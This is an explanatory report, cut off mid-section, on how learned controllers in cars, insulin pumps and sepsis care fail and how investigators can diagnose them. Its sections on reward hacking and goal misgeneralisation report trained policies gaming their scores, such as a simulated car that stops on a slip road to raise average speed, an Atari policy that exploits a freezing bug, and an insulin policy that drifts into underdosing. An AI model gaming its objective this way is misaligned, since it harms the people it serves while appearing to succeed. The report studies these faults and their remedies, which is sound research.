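# Opaque AI in cars, hospitals and factories: how learned controllers go wrong and what investigators can establish

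## How learned controllers work and why their decisions are hard to explain

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions such as braking a car, setting a drug dose or moving a robot arm. It follows a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. Engineers used to write that rule by hand, so a person who wanted to know why the machine had braked could read the rule. In a growing number of cars, medical devices and robots, the policy is now a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs score well. Engineers choose the data and the scoring, but nobody writes the resulting rule, and reading the numbers does not reveal it.

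A controller whose decisions are hard to explain can still have a good safety record. The driverless-taxi company Waymo reports in its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its rate of serious-injury crashes over more than 100 million miles was less than a tenth of the human rate. That is the company's own figure, and an average cannot explain why a particular crash happened. In the United States, two agencies look for such explanations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, determines probable cause and makes recommendations it cannot enforce.

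### One control cycle in a modular system

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead of a car. The car's controller reads the sensors, works out what to do, and sends commands to the steering and brakes, repeating this cycle many times a second. In a modular system, separate pieces of software handle these steps and pass messages to one another. Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes the format of its messages, which makes the cycle easy to follow.

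1. Perception takes in camera images and other sensor data and puts out a list of objects. Each entry in Autoware's list holds a probability that the object exists, its type with a confidence level, and its shape, position and speed. The entry here might read "pedestrian, 0.92, 1.4 metres per second".
2. Prediction adds possible future paths for each object, each with its own confidence. An older version of Autoware's format allows up to ten.
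3. Planning produces a trajectory, a series of points with a speed and an acceleration at each. Autoware's *Planning* also lists "planning factor" messages, which give the reason a module is stopping, slowing or turning the vehicle. A validator checks the trajectory before passing it on.
4. Control turns the trajectory into a target speed, acceleration and steering angle. For vehicles that take pedal commands, according to Autoware's *Control*, one more converter produces those, and the brakes come on.

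A person can read each of these values. If the pedestrian never appeared in the object list, perception failed. If the list included the pedestrian but with a predicted path along the kerb, prediction failed. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes being able to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as the main advantage of the design.

The advantage has limits. Perception is usually a trained network itself, so a log can record that it labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle but not why. Autoware also lets its users replace the rule-based planner with a learned one, and the trajectory message has the same form either way. A fault may also appear in a different stage from the one where it began. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start.

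### The same cycle in an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network replaces the chain with a single trained system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as taking in raw camera images, the car's own motion and sometimes other sensor data, and directly outputting steering angles and acceleration commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once, working back from errors in the final output to the layers that first process the image.

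The pedestrian still affects the computation between image and braking, but only as a pattern spread over many numbers. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) examined the layer just before the output in several research networks of this kind, where a list of numbers, ideally about 256, represents each path the car might take. No entry in that list means "pedestrian", and they write that a single unit typically responds to several unrelated features.

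Investigators can still view the camera images that went in and the command that came out. In networks of the type Motzkus and Bernhard studied, they can also read the scores the network estimated for each candidate path, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. A high collision-avoidance score on a path that led into a pedestrian would prove that the estimate was wrong, but not why. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super also produces a written reasoning trace alongside its trajectory, though such a trace is evidence of what caused an action only once somebody has tested whether the two are connected.

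Developers accept the loss because the modular design also has drawbacks. Nebot and Berrio Perez point to the "long tail" of rare road situations, too many for anyone to write rules for. Information is also lost when modules pass messages to each other. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, saying that the company once preferred explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but gave them up because codifying human values in them was so difficult.

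In practice the two designs overlap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term because many systems described that way keep internal structure. Waymo trains its network end to end, but the network also outputs readable objects and road elements, and a separate layer checks each proposed trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a pure end-to-end network risks "black box failures" and that such a check is indispensable, although the company describes the checking layer as AI-based too. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the companies going further towards a single network, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo. For an investigator, the label matters less than which intermediate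 values the crashed car's version of the software computed and whether it stored them.

### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human experts did in recorded situations. For example, in one video frame the lane bends left and the human driver turned the wheel five degrees, but the untrained network outputs one degree. The training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce this four-degree error, then moves on to the next frame. After millions of frames, the network steers much as the drivers did. However, it has no information about why they steered, and it has little to copy in situations that are rare in the recordings.

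Reinforcement learning trains a policy using a numerical reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use for experiments, a character starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The policy starts with roughly random moves. Whenever a run ends at the coin, training makes the moves of that run more likely, and over many runs the policy learns to play well. The method can also use records of past decisions instead of live trial and error, which matters in medicine, where letting a policy experiment on patients would be unacceptable.

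Driving companies often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first phase of imitation, which produces a policy resembling a good human driver, and a second phase of reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases, many of them simulated. The second phase can push the policy past human performance because it optimises safety directly rather than resemblance to people. It also makes the policy's behaviour depend on the reward, whose design Nebot and Berrio Perez list among the method's difficulties.

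### Three sources of opacity

People call these systems black boxes for three different reasons, and each calls for its own remedy.

The network's internal numbers have no evident meaning, even to someone with full access to the network. Motional, which develops driverless cars, says that neural networks in general are not readily available for introspection. Only research methods for decomposing and testing a network's internal activity can help interpret these numbers.

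Makers choose to disclose little about their data and software. Jones (2025) wrote in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo had revealed "a little more of its secret sauce" when it described its architecture in December 2025. Understanding AI had to infer from an older research paper how Waymo's network probably represents objects, and could find no details about a "safety expert sub-system" shown in a Wayve diagram. Teslarati, a trade site, reports that Tesla has built tools for interpreting its own network. These tools help outside investigators only if Tesla shares them. A regulator or court can end this secrecy by ordering disclosure, but the network's parameters would still be unreadable.

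Updates also change learned controllers over time. Waymo's software flags poor driving in its fleet's records and generates better alternatives as training data. The company then tests the retrained policy in simulation and sends it out to the cars. According to the release notes for *openpilot*, a driver-assistance program from comma.ai, version 0.10 introduced an entirely new training architecture, and version 0.11 changed how the policy picks a highway speed because earlier models had not done so reliably. Retraining can shift parameters throughout a network, so an update aimed at one fault may also change other behaviour. An investigator who tests a car three months after a crash may be testing a different policy, unless someone has preserved the version that was running during the crash.

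### When the score is wrong: reward hacking

Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, so they train the controller on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what they want. Reward hacking occurs when the controller scores well on the proxy but does badly on the intended aim.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

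$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no two cleaning plans are ranked in opposite orders by the proxy and the true reward.

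Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose among actions at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when the proxy or the true reward is constant or when both rank all policies identically. Nearly every score used in practice is therefore hackable. As Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, showing that a score is hackable does not establish that a policy trained on it did any harm.

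Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the strict definition too restrictive and proposed a threshold. They start from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a car, the reference could be ordinary human driving or last month's software. Marklund and colleagues object that the definition leaves the choice of reference open, and that the test treats a policy slightly worse than the reference the same as one that is far worse. Both objections are fair, but the threshold is closer to what an accident inquiry needs because it tests what a trained policy did rather than what a score permits. Experiments with traffic, insulin and sepsis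 controllers provide concrete cases.

### When the score is right: goal misgeneralisation

A policy trained on a correct reward can also go wrong, usually because the situations it encounters in use differ from those in training. This difference is called distribution shift.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in CoinRun. During training they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Then they moved it to random places. The character still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies with skill, generally ignored the coin, and ran to the end of the level. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the training had settled on the simpler rule. Goal misgeneralisation is this competent pursuit of the wrong aim in new situations, although the training signal was correct.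 (Imitation learning has a relative of this fault, in which driving networks pick up a misleading cue from human drivers.)

"Aim" here describes behaviour. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it, but it does require that the policy still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. In one experiment, they tested a simulated agent from earlier work that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order with an expert to follow. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly and incurred repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. The capability condition excludes this second result because the agent was simply incompetent, like a car that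 fails to detect an obstacle.

### Why an investigator needs the distinction

If the car had not braked for the pedestrian on the kerb, several faults could explain it. The training score might have penalised hard braking so heavily that driving on scored better, which would be reward hacking. The score might instead have been sound, but nearly all the pedestrians in the training data crossed at marked crossings, so the policy learned to brake for painted stripes. That would be goal misgeneralisation. Or low sun might have washed out the image, so that nothing in the network responded to the person. The street video and the brake record could be identical in all three cases. A modular log would reveal the third fault, because the object list would be empty, but it might not distinguish the other two.

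These faults need different repairs, and a recall that makes the wrong one can leave the fault in place. A faulty score has to be replaced. More training on the old score may make the controller worse. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A new score does not address goal misgeneralisation, for which the natural repair is more varied training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. A controller that fails to detect a person in low sun needs better sensors or training on images with glare.

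Some tests can distinguish between the three. An investigator with access to the training score can apply it to the recorded approach and to a version in which the car brakes. If driving on scores higher, the score is at fault. If braking scores higher, the investigator can vary the scene in simulation, for example by painting a crossing under the same pedestrian, and see whether the car stops. Even then, several explanations may fit. The CoinRun behaviour was consistent with both "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favour the first. They had the policy, the reward and as many repeat runs as they wanted, whereas a crash investigator may start with one recording and whatever the manufacturer hands over.

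## Traffic, insulin and sepsis controllers trained on a faulty score

An investigator who suspects that a controller learned from a faulty score needs to know how that fault affects its behaviour. Researchers have deliberately created such faults in simulations of traffic and patients, where they wrote both the proxy reward and the true reward and could compare the two. Sepsis treatment is harder to study because the best-known policy learned from hospital records, and nobody can treat a past patient again with different doses. None of these policies controlled vehicles on public roads or patients' doses when its makers reported the results.

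### A merging car that learned to stop

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt simulated a slip road joining a motorway. Most of the cars followed a standard formula for human driving, going as fast as possible but slowing down when the car in front was close. A learned policy controlled the rest. At each step, it received the position and speed of its own cars and their immediate neighbours, and it set how hard its cars accelerated or braked.

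The true reward was higher for short average commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all vehicles, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. Small networks trained on this proxy learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks avoided that slowdown by stopping the automated car on the slip road and keeping it there.

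An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose twenty cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins at 25 metres per second, the other twenty slow from 30 to 27, and the average over all twenty-one is 26.9. If it stays stopped, the twenty keep travelling at 30, the stopped car counts as zero, and the average is 28.6. Average speed is therefore higher when the car stays stopped, even though the people in it never arrive.

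Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulator. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In the merging task, the car's policy switched abruptly from merging to stopping once the network passed a certain size. The researchers call such a jump a phase transition. It matters for testing because results from the smaller networks were a poor guide to what the larger ones would do. True reward also dropped when the researchers kept the network size fixed and let the traffic policy choose its acceleration in finer steps, while proxy reward stayed about level.

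### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, wrong scope

The merging score was one of nine faulty proxies in the study, which used the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a blood-glucose simulator and an Atari game. Pan and colleagues sort the faults into three types.

| Type of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Example from the traffic simulator | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
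| Misweighting | It contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | It uses a different quantity to capture the same idea | Average speed in place of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | It measures over only part of the area or period that matters | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

Nine hand-built cases are too few to rank the types by danger, but they show that a wrong score is sometimes harmless. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully and also earned more real points, although some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and collected the survival reward there.

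A proxy can also cause harm even when it correlates fairly well with the true reward. The researchers ran each policy thirty times and measured the correlation between the two rewards. It was clearly positive in most cases, even where the policy had hacked the score, and negative only for the merging car. A designer therefore cannot establish that a score is safe just by checking that it correlates with the true reward.

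### Insulin, and the question of whose aim counts

The glucose experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that extends one the US drug regulator has approved. Every five minutes the policy received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose. Pan and colleagues trained it on a medical risk index, which reflects how likely the patient is to have a dangerous episode of low blood sugar. Their true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits.

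Larger networks lowered the risk more than small ones but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The extra insulin still cost more than the avoided visits saved. This policy worsened gradually as the networks grew, unlike the merging car's, which worsened suddenly.

Whether this is a failure depends on the patient. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient short of money, who might choose the cheapest plan over the safest one. Many other patients would welcome a controller that reduced their risk of collapse, even if it used some extra insulin.

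*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, used the same simulator but swapped the proxy and the true reward. The proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin, and the true reward was a standard measure of health risk. At each step the policy gave slightly less insulin than a conventional controller would, and over time the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The policy did about eight times worse than the conventional controller on the health measure. This result is more alarming than the earlier one, so accounts of "the glucose experiment" need to make clear which of the two they mean. An inquiry into a real insulin pump would first have to establish whose aim the score was supposed to serve, because the score can be judged faulty only against that aim.

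### How many crashes a driving score tolerates

Both experiments required training a policy and watching it misbehave. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed checks that need only the score. One of them compares three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, it crashes halfway there, or it stays parked. A sensible score puts success first, parking second and the crash last. There is then some crash probability $p$ at which driving and staying parked score the same on average:

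$$p\,U(\text{crash}) + (1-p)\,U(\text{success}) = U(\text{parked})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{U(\text{success}) - U(\text{parked})}{U(\text{success}) - U(\text{crash})}.$$

Here $p$ is the crash risk below which a policy scores higher by driving than by staying parked. (The original uses $p$ for the chance of success, which changes the equation but not the answer.)

Suppose a score gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash. The break-even crash rate is then $p = 10/100$, so a policy that crashes on 9% of its trips still scores better than a parked car. To tolerate only one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer has to set the crash penalty at 999,990 points. A penalty can therefore look severe beside the other terms of a score and still be far too small. The parked car's score corresponds to what Marklund and colleagues call the baseline value, the result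 of deploying no agent. They count performance below it as detrimental.

If the score rewards progress along the way, so that a car earns 4 points before it crashes and loses nothing for the crash, the formula gives $p = 10/6$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a certain crash scores better than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues surveyed nineteen papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. Collisions were possible in nine of the ten, and in seven of those nine, a drive that ended in a crash scored higher than leaving the car parked. One of the seven used the score published with CARLA, a driving simulator, which gave a point for every metre travelled and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimated that a one-kilometre trip that ended in a crash at the halfway mark earned 501 points, while never setting off earned 0.

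The two remaining scores put the outcomes in the right order but were still lax:

- A score for turning at junctions gave about 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash, so $p$ is about 0.17. The turn is only some 20 metres long, which works out at one collision every 0.11 kilometres.
- A score for driving through crowds gave about −31 for success, −120 for staying put and −2,342 for a crash, so $p$ is about 0.04 on a 40-metre route, or one collision every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but its own formula yields −2,342, and only that figure gives the published result.)

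The second of these was the strictest of the nine, but it would still rate a policy as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, based on the researchers' rough estimate of how often those drivers crash.

These sums rest on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, some of which Knox and colleagues had to supply. The gaps are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the conclusion. A more serious limit is that the test covers only the score. Under CARLA's score a completed trip earns 1,003 points, twice as much as the crash, so a policy that can drive safely still scores higher by doing so. The fault matters when the policy can't complete the trip safely, because the score then gives it no incentive to stop. The papers also describe research projects, mostly in simulators and in one case a racing video game, so they are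 not evidence of how any company scores the software in its cars.

One argument for lenient crash penalties is that if the penalty is too high, a policy that still drives badly learns that its best option is never to move, and it stops improving. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty in stages until it reaches its proper value. To set that value, they propose expressing every term of the score in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $20 and parking is worth nothing, driving scores better than parking as long as there is less than one fatal crash in about 580,000 trips.

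In thirteen of the nineteen papers surveyed, the score clearly rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, along with or instead of the outcomes that matter. Knox and colleagues summarise the textbook advice against this as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A penalty for changing lanes, for example, makes a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In the racing game, the cars failed to take the best line round the track partly because the score rewarded them for keeping to the middle. This was the survey's clearest case of a driving policy exploiting its score, and it was a mild one. The researchers found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, and suspect that designers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process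 said they had adjusted the score until the policy behaved acceptably, which can leave faults in situations they did not test.

Incomplete documentation matters as much to an investigator as the scores do. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, the length of a time step, the conditions for ending a run and the rate at which later rewards lose weight. Knox and colleagues had to write to the teams behind the other nine. The scoring problem also applies to modular designs, because their planners rank possible paths by a formula that somebody wrote. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends its criticisms of driving rewards to those formulas.

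### The AI Clinician: learning sepsis doses from past records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Intensive-care doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy to recommend the doses.

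The researchers used the records of about 17,000 admissions to the intensive-care units of one American teaching hospital. They divided each record into four-hour blocks and described the patient in each block by 48 values, including vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state. The 25 possible actions combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. From the records, the researchers estimated how often each action led from one state to another, then computed which action in each state had the highest expected reward. The reward came only at the end of the stay. Survival to 90 days added 100 points and death subtracted 100.

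Survival is much closer to what patients and doctors want than average speed is to a good commute. The weak point lies elsewhere, in estimating what would have happened under doses that the doctors did not give. The team used importance sampling, a method that gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the policy's recommendations. The weight of patient $i$ is

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

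where each factor compares how likely the policy and the doctors were to choose the dose $a_t$ that the patient in state $s_t$ actually received. The weighted average of the outcomes then estimates how well the policy would have done.

By this estimate, the policy did better than the doctors on held-out patients from the first hospital and on a separate set of about 79,000 admissions to 128 hospitals. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations.

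That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Doctors give the largest doses to the patients who look sickest, and those patients die more often whatever the dose. Patients who received far more than the policy recommended would therefore have high mortality even if the recommendation was worthless. Adjusting for the recorded values helps only to the extent that the record includes what the doctor saw at the bedside. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) raised this problem, called confounding by severity, as one of their main concerns in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*.

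Gottesman and colleagues also worried about how few patients the estimate depends on. Suppose a patient's stay involves ten dosing decisions, and the doctor and the policy have an even chance of agreeing on each. Only about one patient in a thousand would then match the policy throughout. A test set of 3,400 patients would contain about three such matches, and nearly all the weight would fall on them and a few near matches. The average may therefore look precise even though it depends on a handful of patients.

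The two problems can combine to produce dangerous advice. Gottesman and colleagues describe learned sepsis policies that recommended very little treatment for the most severely ill patients. Almost all such patients in the records had been treated aggressively, and many had died. The records held hardly any evidence on withholding treatment, so withholding it looked better than treating aggressively. Averages over thousands of patients can hide such recommendations. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) therefore examined individual treatment courses in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, and disputed that the policy had learned optimal treatment.

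Komorowski and colleagues responded in 2019 with a longer account of their methods. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who had worked together on the AI Clinician, had also helped Gottesman write the guidelines, which contain some of the sharpest cautions about this kind of work. Several of the same researchers later tested the policy for specific hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They defined four dangerous dosing scenarios and found that the policy made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of them, with no clear difference in the fourth. They then added safety terms to the reward and retrained the policy, which reduced the hazards further without lowering its estimated performance. This repaired the score directly, but the test again used past records, so it addresses the criticism about reckless dosing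 better than the one about confounding.

In a 2025 successor, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a rule for the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin, a second blood-pressure drug, for patients already receiving the usual first one. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas 31% received it. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were about a fifth lower where treatment had followed the rule. Many more patients have treatment that matches the rule when it covers one yes-or-no decision than when it covers a long series of doses, which eases the problem of small numbers. Unrecorded differences in severity could still account for part of the result, and only a randomized trial could rule that out.

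### Keeping a policy close to behaviour that people trust

Designers can correct a fault in a score once they know about it, but limiting the damage from faults they have not found is harder. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing an unknown policy's choices with those a small network made in the same situations. People had checked the network and found it acceptable, so large differences were treated as a warning. On the merging car task, the best of the three detectors rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

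Laidlaw and colleagues built the comparison into training instead. In *Correlated Proxies* they measured average speed and commute time under ordinary simulated human driving and found that the two agreed well. The agreement collapsed only when the trained policy created a situation that human drivers almost never create, a car parked indefinitely on a slip road. Their remedy therefore subtracts a penalty for ending up in situations that a trusted base policy rarely reaches. Training maximises

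$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ is how often the policy $\pi$ meets each situation and takes each action in it, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the same for the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how far the two differ, and it grows steeply when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does. If human drivers are stationary on the slip road 0.1% of the time and the new policy is stationary there half the time, that situation alone adds about 250 to $\chi^2$. The strength of the penalty depends on $\sigma$, the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy, and on $r$, the correlation between proxy and true reward. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.44 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.95 when it is 0.3, so the penalty is stronger when the proxy is less reliable.

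An older version of the idea penalises unusual actions but ignores the situations they lead to. This is a weakness with the insulin policy, because each of its slightly low doses counts as only a small departure from the usual dose. The table gives the true reward in thousands, and values closer to zero are better.

| Training method in *Correlated Proxies* | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | −57.4 | −599.0 |
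| Base policy, imitating a conventional controller | −2.3 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual actions | −1.3 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.2 | −47.6 |
| True reward, normally unavailable | −0.9 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and glucose simulators, the full penalty prevented the collapse and improved on the base policy by more than 80% as much as training on the true reward would have. The penalty on actions alone worked for traffic but failed to improve on the base policy for glucose. In the pandemic simulator, even the best variant achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Penalising unfamiliar behaviour also limits how much a policy can improve when the best behaviour is unfamiliar.

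The figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Each is the median of five training runs at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who lacks the true reward could not choose the strength that way. The median can also hide bad runs. One variant for traffic had a median of −1.3 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong.

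### Training against the worst score that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the designer's ignorance. If all that anyone knows is that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, then many different true rewards are possible. They train the policy to do as well as it can under the least favourable of these. The problem turns out to have an exact solution. With the proxy rescaled to have an average of zero and a spread of one under the reference policy, training maximises

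$$r\,J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)^2}.$$

The formula closely resembles the one from *Correlated Proxies*. The main difference is inside the second square root, where part of the departure from the reference policy goes unpenalised if it raises the proxy reward. Across simulators including the traffic and glucose ones, the new method did better than the earlier one under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true reward. It therefore mainly protects against scores that are worse than those in the tests.

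Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's second network, which it relies on to estimate how unusual each situation is, had received too little training. As a result, some policies still entered situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the second network for longer reduced the problem and improved the earlier method's worst-case results. The comparison is incomplete, however, because the researchers excluded runs that entered such situations from the reward averages and reported their frequency separately.

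A variant of the method is more directly useful for diagnosing faults. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars, and computes which weights would be worst for a given policy. A designer can use a large weight on one quantity to identify where the policy is vulnerable and which part of the score to revise. The variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on a quantity missing from its list. The researchers did not apply it to glucose control, where each reward consisted of a single quantity.

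Both remedies need a reference policy that people have good reason to trust, and a value for $r$ that nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of $r$ and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose because these gave the best worst-case results. Human driving and conventional insulin controllers are natural reference policies. Doctors' own dosing is a less suitable reference for sepsis care, because it is the practice that the learned policy was meant to improve.

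## Driving networks that learned the wrong cue from human drivers

Human driving served as the trusted reference in the traffic experiments. A network can also learn to drive by imitating human drivers, which leaves it no reward to exploit. It can still go wrong if it picks up a cue that accompanies the drivers' actions but does not cause them. Researchers call this causal confusion.

### The brake light on the dashboard

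De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the fault with two imagined networks of the same design. Both learn from the same recordings, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, but the dashboard is masked in the second network's images. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians.

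Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds while a camera records ten frames a second, with the car's brake indicator light in view. The light is on in 29 of the 30 braking frames, all but the first, in which the driver decided to brake. A network that brakes whenever the light is on gets only that frame wrong, and a light is much easier to detect than a pedestrian. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking.

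So extra information can make a network better at predicting recorded drives but worse at driving. De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, a table-tennis game, they printed the action as a digit in the corner of the screen. The network that saw the digit made smaller errors on demonstrations held back from training than the network that didn't, but it scored lower when it played.

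Wang and colleagues tested driving networks in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's own past path had a lower prediction error on recorded driving than one without it (0.834 against 0.989), but it scored only 145 for distance driven, against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4. The collision counts varied so much that their ranges overlap, but the network with the past path also needed more human interventions.

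### Finding the right cue by intervention

Investigators often cannot tell from recordings whether the pedestrian or the light caused the braking, because the two nearly always appear together. De Haan and colleagues therefore change the network's input and observe the result.

1. They treat each input as a possible cause. Three inputs, such as a pedestrian, the brake light and the lane position, give $2^3 = 8$ combinations of causes.
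2. They train one network to cope with every combination. At each training step they hide a random set of inputs and tell the network which ones are missing.
3. They pick a combination, let the network act through a whole run with only those inputs, and record the total reward.
4. After each run they estimate how much each input raises or lowers the total, and they try promising combinations more often. In the end they keep the best one.

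The network performs badly in runs where it can use the brake light, so the procedure gives the light a low weight and excludes it. Estimating one weight per input also keeps the search manageable, since thirty inputs would otherwise give about a billion combinations to compare. A second version replaces the trial runs with an expert, who says what to do in the situations where the network's actions vary most between combinations.

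In two simple control tasks, the trial runs identified the true causes after tens of attempts. They also restored all the lost performance in two of three Atari games and part of it in the third. Asking an expert worked in the control tasks but not in the Atari games.

The procedure needs each input to represent a single quantity. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one control task so that each number mixed several quantities, the results got worse. Camera pixels also mix quantities, so another network has to separate these first. During trial runs, the driving network also acts on wrong cues, which is harmless in a game but not on a road. De Haan and colleagues had validated their remedy only in simple synthetic settings, though they had broader evidence of the fault.

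### Cars that stop and stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a version of the fault in the CARLA simulator. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and a turning instruction. It learned from a programmed driver with full knowledge of the simulated town, so the fault does not depend on human weakness in the demonstrations.

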